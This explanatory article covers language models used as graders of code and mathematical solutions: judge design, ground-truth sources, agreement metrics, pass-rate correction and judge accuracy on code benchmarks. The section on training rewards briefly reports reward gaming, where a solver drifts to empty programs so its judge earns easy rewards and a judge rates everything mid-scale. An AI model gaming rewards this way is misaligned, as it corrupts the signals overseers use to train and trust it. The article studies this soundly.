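# Language models as graders of code and mathematics: reliability, rating scales and final-answer grading

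## What does it mean for a language model to grade code or mathematics?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can both write answers and grade them. Researchers and AI companies now use them to check computer programs and grade solutions to competition-mathematics problems, mostly because expert graders are slow and expensive. A language model in this role is called a *judge*. When a model grades its own answers, usually to pick the best of several, the practice is called *self-verification*.

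The language model acting as judge receives a prompt containing the problem, the answer and an instruction to grade. It writes some analysis and ends with a verdict or a number in a fixed format that ordinary software can read. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write this as J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q) in *CodeJudgeBench*, a collection of 5,352 pairs of right and wrong answers to coding tasks. Here p is the programming task, r the response or responses, q the instruction to act as a judge, ⊕ whatever formatting joins them, and J the resulting judgment.

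In an early example from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 judged two models' answers to a school problem about the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One model answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 declared $295 correct, and in its analysis it added 100, 90 and 90 to get 295. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 found when the researchers asked it the question on its own, so seeing a wrong answer had led it to make an arithmetic mistake that it did not otherwise make.

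Models that grade mathematics are a little older than that experiment. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to output the probability that a solution to a grade-school problem is correct. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one with the highest probability, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Zheng and colleagues instead gave general-purpose chat models instructions in plain English, without special training, and named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model). They mainly studied the quality of chat replies, on which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. GPT-4 was less reliable on mathematics. It compared two answers to each of ten problems, once in each order, and accepted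 a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. The count fell to 6 when GPT-4 was told to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution it had written beforehand, without seeing the two answers. Judges have become far more capable since then, but the format of their prompts has changed little.

### Choices in the design of a judge

Whoever builds a judge has to decide what information to give it. A judge given only the problem and the answer to be graded must work out what a correct answer would look like. An *answer key*, which gives the known correct *final answer*, removes most of that work. The final answer is the number, expression or choice that a solution states at its end. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a judge that uses an answer key from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for problems at the level of the International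 Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It extracts the final answer from a solution and decides whether that answer is equivalent to the key. Its instructions are to give no partial credit, to fail any solution without a clear final answer, and not to grade the reasoning.

Software that compares strings of characters can reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the key. For example, it would reject "all real numbers except −4" if the key reads (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞), although the two mean the same. Some benchmark makers avoid this by choosing only problems whose answers are numbers or expressions that algebra software can read. Luong and colleagues chose to keep the other problems and use a language model to compare the answers.

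An answer key is not enough to grade a proof, because a problem that begins "Prove that" already states its conclusion. The judge may also receive a *reference solution*, which is a full worked solution for comparison, and a *rubric*, which sets out criteria for awarding points. A rubric for one problem is called a *marking scheme*. The marking schemes in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) list checkpoints, point deductions and steps that earn no points. The accompanying prompt presents the scheme as advice, because a valid proof may take a different approach from both the scheme and the reference solution.

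The next decision is how many answers to show the model at once. *Pointwise scoring* grades each answer on its own, while *pairwise scoring* puts two answers to the same problem in one prompt. Zheng and colleagues described the trade-off early on. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, so 16 answers make 120 pairs. Pointwise scoring takes less compute, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores may shift when the judge model changes.

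The verdict can be a pass or fail, a mark on a scale, or something more descriptive. For proofs, Luong and colleagues use the IMO's range of 0 to 7 but define only four marks for the judge: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for substantial partial progress and 0 for the rest. For code, *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) asks judges to say how a program fails. A program may crash, print the wrong output, run past a two-second limit or fail to compile, and different tests may expose different faults in the same program. The easiest version of the task has three labels, and the hardest has nine, one for correct programs and eight for kinds and combinations of failure.

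Grading code also involves choosing whether the judge can run the program or must predict its behavior by reading it. This choice has no close counterpart for a written proof. Jiang and colleagues study judges that only read, on the grounds that running large numbers of programs takes computing power and a good deal of technical set-up. Zhao and colleagues also forbid execution, but because they want to measure how well models understand code. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) restricted the judge further when they had it choose among proposed fixes for 300 real bug reports from Python projects. The judge saw the report and the edited lines, but not the rest of the project or any record of the code running.

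### The ground truth behind a grade

To check whether a judge is right, researchers need a verdict they trust more than the judge's. This verdict is called the *ground truth*, and it comes in four main kinds.

For programs, the standard of correctness is usually a set of *unit tests*, inputs paired with the outputs that a correct program must produce. Jiang and colleagues take theirs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and count a program as good if it passes every test and as bad otherwise. A program with a rare bug will still pass if no test triggers the bug. To reduce this risk, Zhao and colleagues required more than 20, 40 or 80 tests per problem, depending on the difficulty level, and kept only 457 of 5,000 problems.

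For mathematics problems with short answers, the ground truth is the answer key. Grading against it checks only the final answer and not the reasoning, so a lucky guess counts as a success. Luong and colleagues tried to make guessing harder by rewriting their problems. For example, where the original asked whether a whole number with a certain property exists, they asked for the smallest such number.

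Proofs need marks from human experts, which Luong and colleagues released for 1,000 solutions. Such marks involve some judgment, since an expert has to decide whether a claim needs more justification than the solver gave. Even so, Luong and colleagues describe olympiad marking as fairly consistent. Most solutions earn either 5 to 7 points or 0 to 2, and the marking scheme usually determines which.

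The strictest kind of ground truth is a *machine-checked proof*. The solver, or a translator, writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a conventional program checks that every step follows from the ones before. This settles whether the steps are valid, but the problem itself may still be mistranslated, in which case the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Measured against any of these, a judge can pass a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or fail a right one (a *false negative*). Errors in the ground truth distort these counts. If a judge rejects a program for a real bug that the unit tests miss, the tests label the program correct, and the judge's correct rejection counts as a false negative.

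### What people use the grades for

One use is scoring benchmarks. Luong and colleagues use their answer-checking judge to measure how many of 400 olympiad problems each of a dozen or so models gets right. A judge that is equally lenient with every model raises all the scores but may not change the ranking. Leniency toward one model's way of writing is more damaging because it can move that model up the ranking unfairly.

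Another use of a grader is choosing among several attempts at the same problem. The possible gain is the difference between *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt is right, and *pass@N*, the chance that at least one of N attempts is. This difference is large even for very strong models. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of tasks that models carry out at a computer's command line. Going from one attempt to five adds 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. To get that gain in practice, someone or something has to recognize the right attempt. A judge can do this for programs, final answers or whole proofs, as in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), where a judge picks the best of n proofs. A judge can also grade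 unfinished work. Buvanesh and colleagues stop their models at intervals, have a judge estimate how likely each partial solution is to end in a correct answer, and drop the lowest-scoring quarter.

When scores are used to choose among solutions, their absolute level doesn't matter as long as a correct solution scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues found that generating more solutions per problem improved their results up to about 400, after which the results got worse. They attribute the decline to wrong solutions that happen to receive high scores, which start to appear when the pool is large enough.

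Grades also serve as rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that received higher rewards. Singh and colleagues train one model as solver and judge together. As a solver, it receives 1 if its program passes every test and 0 otherwise. As a judge, it rates two programs at a time. The researchers convert each rating to a number v between 0 and 1 and compare it with the program's test result y, which is 0 or 1. The reward for each program is 1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y and 0 otherwise, and the judge receives the average of the two rewards.

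Without the cut-off at 0.2, the model learned to rate every program near the middle of the scale, which is never badly wrong but isn't useful. Singh and colleagues also train the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program. If both programs may be wrong, the solver can drift into submitting empty programs, because the judge then collects easy rewards for failing them.

### Two prompts from the V1 paper

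What it means for a language model to grade code or mathematics depends largely on what it is instructed to grade. For example, the appendix to Singh and colleagues' paper includes two prompts for pointwise scoring, one for code and one for mathematics. Both require written reasoning followed by a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Neither includes an answer key, a reference solution or test results.

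In the code prompt, the judge acts as an expert code reviewer and rates the correctness of a solution. It must analyze the problem's requirements, then invent test cases, including unusual ones, and trace the program on them without running it. It must also give higher scores to programs that are robust and fault-tolerant.

In the mathematics prompt, the judge plays an expert contest grader and rates correctness by the final answer alone. It may read the reasoning, but only as evidence about whether the stated answer can be trusted, and it must give no credit for rigor or for the quality of the method. The two scales share their numbers and little else:

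| Rating | Label for code | Label for mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | correct and robust | certainly correct |
| 8 | no label | very likely correct |
| 5 | borderline | uncertain or borderline |
| 3 | no label | likely incorrect |
| 1 | incorrect | certainly incorrect |

The mathematics labels form a scale of confidence. The final answer is either right or wrong, and the judge uses the number to show how sure it is. The code labels mix confidence with quality. If a judge is certain that a program fails, but only on one very rare input, it could choose 1 for "incorrect" or 5 for "borderline". A judge that has no idea whether a program works would also choose 5. The top code label adds robustness, but the ground truth counts any program that passes every test as correct, however fragile it is.

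Grading only the final answer suits the contests that Singh and colleagues use, AIME and HMMT, two American competitions whose problems have short answers. But a high rating then gives no information about the argument. In an example from Luong and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model had to find every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. The model tried only straight lines, found g(x) = 5x, and claimed that this was the only solution. The final answer is right, so the solution deserves a 10 under the mathematics prompt's instructions, although it would earn few points or none at an olympiad.

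For pairwise scoring, Singh and colleagues keep the same labels and ask for one rating per solution. The solution with the higher rating wins, and equal ratings are a tie. This method picked correct answers more often in their experiments. Buvanesh and colleagues reused the pairwise version of the mathematics prompt, including the instruction to grade only the final answer, and extended it from two solutions to any number K, usually four. They also added a request to compare and contrast the solutions before rating them. For a set of logic puzzles and games, they changed only the description of the judge in the prompt, from a grader of mathematics contests to a grader of reasoning puzzles.

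## How is a judge's agreement with the truth measured?

Researchers measure a judge by giving it answers that already have a ground-truth verdict and counting how often its verdict differs. In an invented example, a judge grades 100 solutions to a set of mathematics problems, of which 30 are right and 70 are wrong. It passes 27 of the right solutions and 14 of the wrong ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
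|---|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong solutions | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

The simplest measure is *accuracy* (also called exact match or raw agreement), the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. Here it is (27 + 56) / 100, or 83%. But a judge that marked every solution wrong without reading it would score 70%, because 70 of the 100 solutions are wrong. On hard proof problems, where few attempts succeed, such a judge can score even higher.

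The *true positive rate*, also called *recall* or *sensitivity*, is the share of right solutions that the judge passes, here 27 out of 30, or 90%. The *true negative rate*, or *specificity*, is the share of wrong solutions that the judge fails, here 56 out of 70, or 80%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither changes just because a set contains more wrong solutions. A judge that fails everything has a true negative rate of 100% and a true positive rate of 0%.

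*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for judges that check mathematical solutions step by step, combines the two rates in two ways. *Balanced accuracy* is their ordinary average, 85% in the example. *Balanced F1* is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.90 × 0.80 / (0.90 + 0.80), or about 0.85. The two measures differ more when the rates are far apart. For the judge that fails everything, balanced accuracy is 50% and balanced F1 is 0. Some papers call balanced F1 "F1", which usually means the harmonic mean of recall and precision.

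### Precision and the share of right answers

*Precision* is the share of passed solutions that are right. In the example it is 27 out of 41, or about 66%. About a third of the solutions that pass are wrong, even though the judge catches 80% of wrong solutions, because there are so many wrong solutions to begin with.

Precision is much lower on harder problems, where fewer solutions are right. Suppose that only 5 in 100 solutions are right and the judge's two rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 solutions, it passes 45 of the 50 right ones and 190 of the 950 wrong ones. Precision falls to 45 out of 235, or about 19%. If a developer used these verdicts as training rewards, about four out of five rewards would go to wrong solutions. Precision measured on easy problems is therefore a poor estimate of precision on hard ones.

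The name of an error rate doesn't always make its denominator clear. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compares a judge with people on 600 proofs and reports 8.7% false accepts and 18.1% false rejects. The judge accepts a proof only if all eight runs find no error, and people accepted 91.3% of the proofs that passed this test. The 8.7% is therefore the share of proofs the judge accepted that people rejected, which is one minus precision. The same results show that the judge accepted about 7% of all wrong proofs and rejected about 21% of all right ones.

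### Agreement beyond chance

*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e is the agreement expected from a judge that passes 41% of solutions at random. Such a judge would correctly pass 0.41 × 0.30 = 12.3% of all solutions and correctly fail 0.59 × 0.70 = 41.3%, so it would agree with the truth on 53.6%. Kappa is then (0.83 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536), or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The judge that fails everything gets 0, because its 70% agreement is what chance would give.

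Kappa also depends on the share of correct solutions. When that share drops to 5%, the same judge's kappa drops to about 0.25, so kappas from two benchmarks with different shares of correct solutions aren't directly comparable.

| Measure | Question it answers | 30% right | 5% right | Failing everything, 30% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the verdict correct on this set? | 83% | 80.5% | 70% |
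| True positive rate (recall) | How many right solutions get through? | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| True negative rate | How many wrong solutions does the judge catch? | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Precision | How far can one trust a pass? | 66% | 19% | undefined |
| Balanced F1 | Is the judge good with both right and wrong solutions? | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | How much better than chance is the agreement? | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0 |

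When a judge gives marks instead of verdicts, researchers often use a *rank correlation*, most commonly Spearman's. It compares how the judge's marks and the experts' marks order the solutions, and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Suppose experts marked the 100 solutions from 0 to 5 and the judge gave each one two points more. The rank correlation would be 1 although every mark would be wrong. The judge could still pick the best of several attempts, but its average mark would be two points too high. Some versions of another measure, the intraclass correlation, penalize a constant shift.

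### Judges that are consistent but wrong

A judge's agreement with itself is easier to measure because it requires no ground truth. To measure this *test-retest reliability*, researchers run the judge several times on the same items and check whether its verdicts repeat. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) included this test in *Reliability without Validity*, a study of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. They found that a judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still be bad at judging.

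The clearest case was Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chat replies with human preferences, it had the highest test-retest reliability of any judge tested, 0.992 out of 1, but also the largest position bias. Each pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose its favored position about 69% of the time, a bias of 0.192. On JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs have objectively correct verdicts and include mathematics and coding, it changed its verdict on 37% of pairs when the order changed. Its kappa was 0.289, although its test-retest reliability was 0.979. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was less repeatable, at 0.901, but far more often correct, with a kappa of 0.720. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may understate some judges' abilities.

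On MT-Bench, exact match exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points for every judge, probably mostly because exact match leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but that probably explains only a small part of it. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. If the three possible verdicts (first better, second better, tie) are about equally common, as the paper assumes, chance agreement is about one third, and that exact match would give a kappa of 0.77.

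Another way to check validity is to edit the answers. A good judge should keep its verdict when an edit is irrelevant and change it when the edit affects what is being graded. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) scores judges on both and reports 0.945 for keeping the verdict and only 0.319 for changing it.

Agreement among several judges doesn't prove that their scores are valid either. In a small study outside mathematics and code, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges agreed with one another on how comprehensive legal analyses were more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance). Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The correlations may be weak partly because that average is unreliable, since the annotators barely agreed among themselves.

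### Correcting an observed pass rate

If a judge's error rates are known, it can still give a good estimate of how many solutions are right. In the example the judge passes 41% of solutions, although only 30% are right. Write θ for the true share of right solutions, p for the observed pass rate, q₁ for the true positive rate and q₀ for the true negative rate. The passes consist of right solutions that the judge accepts and wrong ones that it misses:

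p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.41 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.21 / 0.70 = 0.30. The correction recovers the overall share of correct solutions but doesn't show which of the 41 passed solutions are wrong.

The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to judges and showed that the uncorrected pass rate can be too high or too low. The example judge overstates the share of right solutions when that share is below two thirds and understates it when the share is above two thirds. Two models with true scores of 30% and 90% would appear to score 41% and 83%, which keeps their order but shrinks the gap between them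 from 60 points to 42.

Researchers have to estimate q₁ and q₀ from a *calibration set*, a sample of answers with both a human label and a verdict from the judge. This set can have a different share of right answers from the set being scored, because each rate is calculated from only right answers or only wrong ones. Precision depends on that share, so an estimate from one set can be far off on another. In the example, 66% of passes were right on the first set, but only 19% were right on the harder set.

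A small calibration set leaves a lot of uncertainty. For the 100 solutions in the example, with a calibration set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.46. Judging more solutions narrows the interval, but even an unlimited number would leave it about 0.17 wide, because the error rates would still be uncertain.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, GPT-5.4 had a true positive rate of 0.871 and a true negative rate of 0.968. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the rates are the same on those pairs.

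### When the correction breaks down

The denominator, q₁ + q₀ − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 0.70 in the example, 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Because the formula divides by J, a weak judge magnifies any error in the observed pass rate. At a J of 0.1, an error of one percentage point becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

A more serious problem arises when the judge's error rates differ between the models it grades. Suppose a second model also gets 30 of 100 problems right, but its wrong solutions are more persuasive and the judge catches only 60% of them. The judge then passes 27 right solutions and 28 wrong ones. The uncorrected scores are 41% and 55%, a gap of 14 points between two equally good models. If a researcher corrects both scores with the error rates measured on the first model, the scores become 30% and 50%, and the false gap grows to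 20 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data when comparing two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was better by 4.8 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind. The 95% interval for that corrected gap ran from −49.3 to −19.4, which wrongly implied strong evidence that Qwen was better. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

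Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but widened the interval to between −63.5 and +52.8 points. Another method, PPI++, starts from the average human label on each model's own calibration answers and uses the judge only to adjust it. It correctly showed Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true 4.8. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically equal, the correction with shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, although the measured difference in J was small enough to be chance. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

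### A judge that accepts nearly everything

Low true negative rates are easy to overlook when most answers are right. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and all 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

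Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those two rates would be correct about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that passed everything, and its kappa would be about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also passed the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. The judges were models from 2025 and earlier, and they graded explanations of bugs rather than the programs themselves.

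Jain and colleagues used 14 judges to estimate what share of a model's feedback was valid. Oddly, the worst estimate by a single judge was too low by 17.6 percentage points, at 75.2% when the true share was 92.8%. A majority vote of all 14 judges had a worst error of 14.8 points, partly because nearly a tenth of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. Repairing some of these verdicts reduced the worst error to 4.8 points. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges rejected brought it down to 2.8 points. Voting could not catch all the invalid feedback, because every judge missed the same quarter or so of it.

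Their most accurate method was a regression built on the equation for p above. For each of the 196 combinations of a judge and a model, it predicts the pass rate from the model's share of valid feedback and the judge's two error rates. It fits these 42 unknown values to the observed pass rates, with a penalty for departing from the human labels. Without human labels, the method was off by 15.8 points. With labels for five models, its average error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

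That result is less impressive than it appears because the six models' true shares all lay between 86.5% and 95.4%. Guessing each model's share as the average of the other five would have given an average error of about 2.3 points. The regression also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology data.

### Errors in the ground truth

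Errors in the ground truth can come from disagreement among experts, especially about proofs, as well as from incomplete unit tests. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, several experts graded answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades. On a scale from 0 to 3 for overall progress, they gave the same grade 56.2% of the time and were within one point 89.6% of the time. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was wrong.

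Two expert teachers in *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), a study of handwritten student mathematics, agreed on about 76% of items. Their weighted kappa, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.45. A judge is unlikely to agree much more closely with either teacher. But some disagreements have a correct resolution. Markers for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) graded about a tenth of its proofs twice, and most of the inconsistencies came from errors that one marker had overlooked.

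The usual way to check an expert's grade is to have a second expert grade the same solution. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a set of university-level proofs, two experts graded each problem independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts marked all 48 solutions separately and then agreed on one mark for each. Experts' grades also need to be independent of the judge. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, experts graded more than 40% of solutions twice, but they could also consult an AI-generated judgment before deciding. If it swayed them, similar judges would seem to agree with experts more than they really do.

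Answer keys can also be wrong. In the invented example, suppose that five of the 14 supposedly wrong solutions that the judge passed are right. Correcting the key raises the judge's accuracy from 83% to 88% and its precision from 66% to 78%, even though its verdicts are the same.

This happened in Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When consulted, the experts who had contributed the problems found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, all of these answers were right, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50. With a model this strong, a few wrong answer keys can outnumber its real mistakes. Chandra and colleagues had even asked for numerical answers so that they wouldn't need a judge, which would have added another source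 of error. They later found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, and widened the key to accept the choices the models had made.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine six older benchmarks. On three of them, they reviewed 152 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. Only four of these failures were the model's mistakes. The rest came from faulty questions, faulty keys or software that didn't recognize an equivalent answer. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after corrections. But the corrected set kept only 116 of the original 202 questions, and the audit had looked for faults only among questions that the model failed. Dropping 86 questions with a score of zero would by itself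 raise 47.3% to about 82%. CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter physics, provides better evidence because the team kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 and used the same grading method before and after. The model's score there rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

The benchmarks used to test judges have the same problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a pair of answers from RM-Bench, where a judge must prefer the right answer to the wrong one. The question asks for the fraction equal to 0.72666…, with the 6 repeating. The answer labeled correct is 242/333 and the one labeled wrong is 8/11. The correct fraction is 109/150, so a judge would be right to reject both answers, but it gets credit only for choosing 242/333.

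## How well do language models judge whether code is correct?

A judge that can't run a program must work out from the problem statement what the program should print, including for unusual inputs that the statement doesn't mention. Then it must trace the program's steps to see what it actually prints. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short Python program that should count the prime numbers up to 300. For each number, the program looks for a divisor and adds one to the count if it finds none. But the search starts at 1, which divides every number, so the program prints 0 instead of 62. Only one digit in the code is wrong, and a reader who recognizes the standard method could easily miss it.

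Contest problems also set a time limit, so the judge has to estimate how long the program would take. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the smallest total change needed to turn every number in a list into the same palindrome, a number that reads the same in both directions. One program tries all of the roughly 110,000 palindromes below a billion. For a list of 100,000 numbers, that takes about 11 billion subtractions, which is far too slow. The other program tries only the 1,000 palindromes closest to the median of the list, and it passed all the tests. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, identified the exhaustive program as slow but still chose it, on the grounds that the shortcut might not always work.

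### Accuracy on CodeJudgeBench

CodeJudgeBench tests this kind of judging on three tasks. For the code-writing task, Jiang and colleagues took 1,055 contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025 and had seven models each write several programs per problem. For each model and problem, they randomly picked one program that passed the unit tests and one that failed, skipping cases where the model's programs all passed or all failed. This left 2,103 pairs.

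For the repair task, three of the models got failed programs back with the error message and tried to fix them. Each of the 2,409 pairs contains one repair that worked and one that didn't. The judge sees the problem, the faulty program, the error message and both repairs. In the test-writing task, a model received a problem and an input and had to work out the correct output. Without seeing a program, the judge must then pick the correct test from a pair, where one test has the right output and the other has a wrong output for a different input (840 pairs).

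Most of the 26 judges received the same instructions: solve the problem first, then say which answer is better, with no ties allowed. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the accuracy of twelve judges in 2025. A *reasoning model* is trained to write out long working before it answers.

| Judge | Reasoning model | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests | Average |
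|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4 Opus | yes | 75.9% | 81.4% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | yes | 72.9% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 66.3% | 70.9% | 65.7% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
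| RM-R1-32B | yes | 65.8% | 63.9% | 58.2% | 62.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught-70B | no | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | no | 59.5% | 59.3% | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | no | 54.0% | 45.6% | 59.2% | 52.9% |

All 17 reasoning models had a higher average than any of the nine others. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat Self-Taught and Skywork-Critic, which have 70 billion and were trained specifically as judges. Its advantage came from judging newly written and repaired code, and it did little better than guessing when judging unit tests. Training as a judge didn't clearly help reasoning models either. RM-R1-32B had such training and scored almost 14 points below QwQ-32B, a general model of the same size. Jiang and colleagues think the data used to train judges contains too little code and too many general human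 preferences.

The paper attributes the success of reasoning models to their tendency to check their own work. That is plausible, but the experiment compares different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning. The reasoning models were mostly newer, so better training in general could explain part of the gap.

Jiang and colleagues also sorted the pairs by difficulty, counting a pair as hard if few of the strongest judges chose the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 98.9% of the easy code-writing pairs and 62.2% of the hard ones, and many judges scored below 50% on the hard ones. Low scores on the hard pairs result partly from this definition, so they don't show that judges do worse than guessing on difficult programs.

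Judges' accuracy also varied with which model wrote the programs. When it saw only the code, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right program in 90.5% of pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 82.8% of pairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72.9% of its own pairs. The average over twelve judges fell in the same order, from 79.5% to 69.3% to 62.1%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that judges react to coding style. Another likely reason is that a strong model solves the easier problems every time, so those problems drop out of its set. The remaining pairs come from harder problems and probably contain subtler mistakes.

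This matters when applying the 2025 scores to the models of late 2026. A current model would surely do better on the same pairs, but in practice it would judge programs written by current models, whose remaining mistakes are harder to find.

### Earlier evidence, and pass or fail verdicts

CodeJudge-Eval (2024) tests whether models can judge programs rather than write them, because a model may pass a code-writing test by memorizing one correct solution and still be unable to recognize the errors in someone else's program. Even the strongest models of that year struggled to label the programs correctly. Jiang and colleagues also warn that skill at writing code doesn't guarantee skill at judging it.

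Pairwise comparisons and single verdicts are both useful evidence, because a judge that must prefer one of two programs can't show how strict it is by passing or failing both, as it could if it saw them one at a time. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) studied single verdicts, along with judgments of short descriptions of code. Its motivation was that automatic metrics capture only part of quality and large human evaluations cost too much. OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo was the most reliable judge on both tasks, while smaller models often passed incorrect programs.

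Moon and colleagues measured the two error rates separately, on 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect human-written program. On the Python programs, GPT-4o passed 84.7% of the correct ones and failed 63.1% of the incorrect ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 64.2% of the correct ones and failed 80.7% of the incorrect ones. Their balanced accuracies were 73.9% and 72.5%, so the two models distinguished correct from incorrect programs about equally well and differed mainly in strictness. Both models are from 2024, and neither is a reasoning model.

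### Comments and variable names

In the July 2026 version of CodeJudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues found that all 26 judges were sensitive to changes that don't affect what the code does, such as the order of the answers, the names of variables and misleading comments. In their 2025 experiments, swapping the order alone changed accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favored the second answer on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B did better when the right answer came first for programs and when it came second for repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was affected least.

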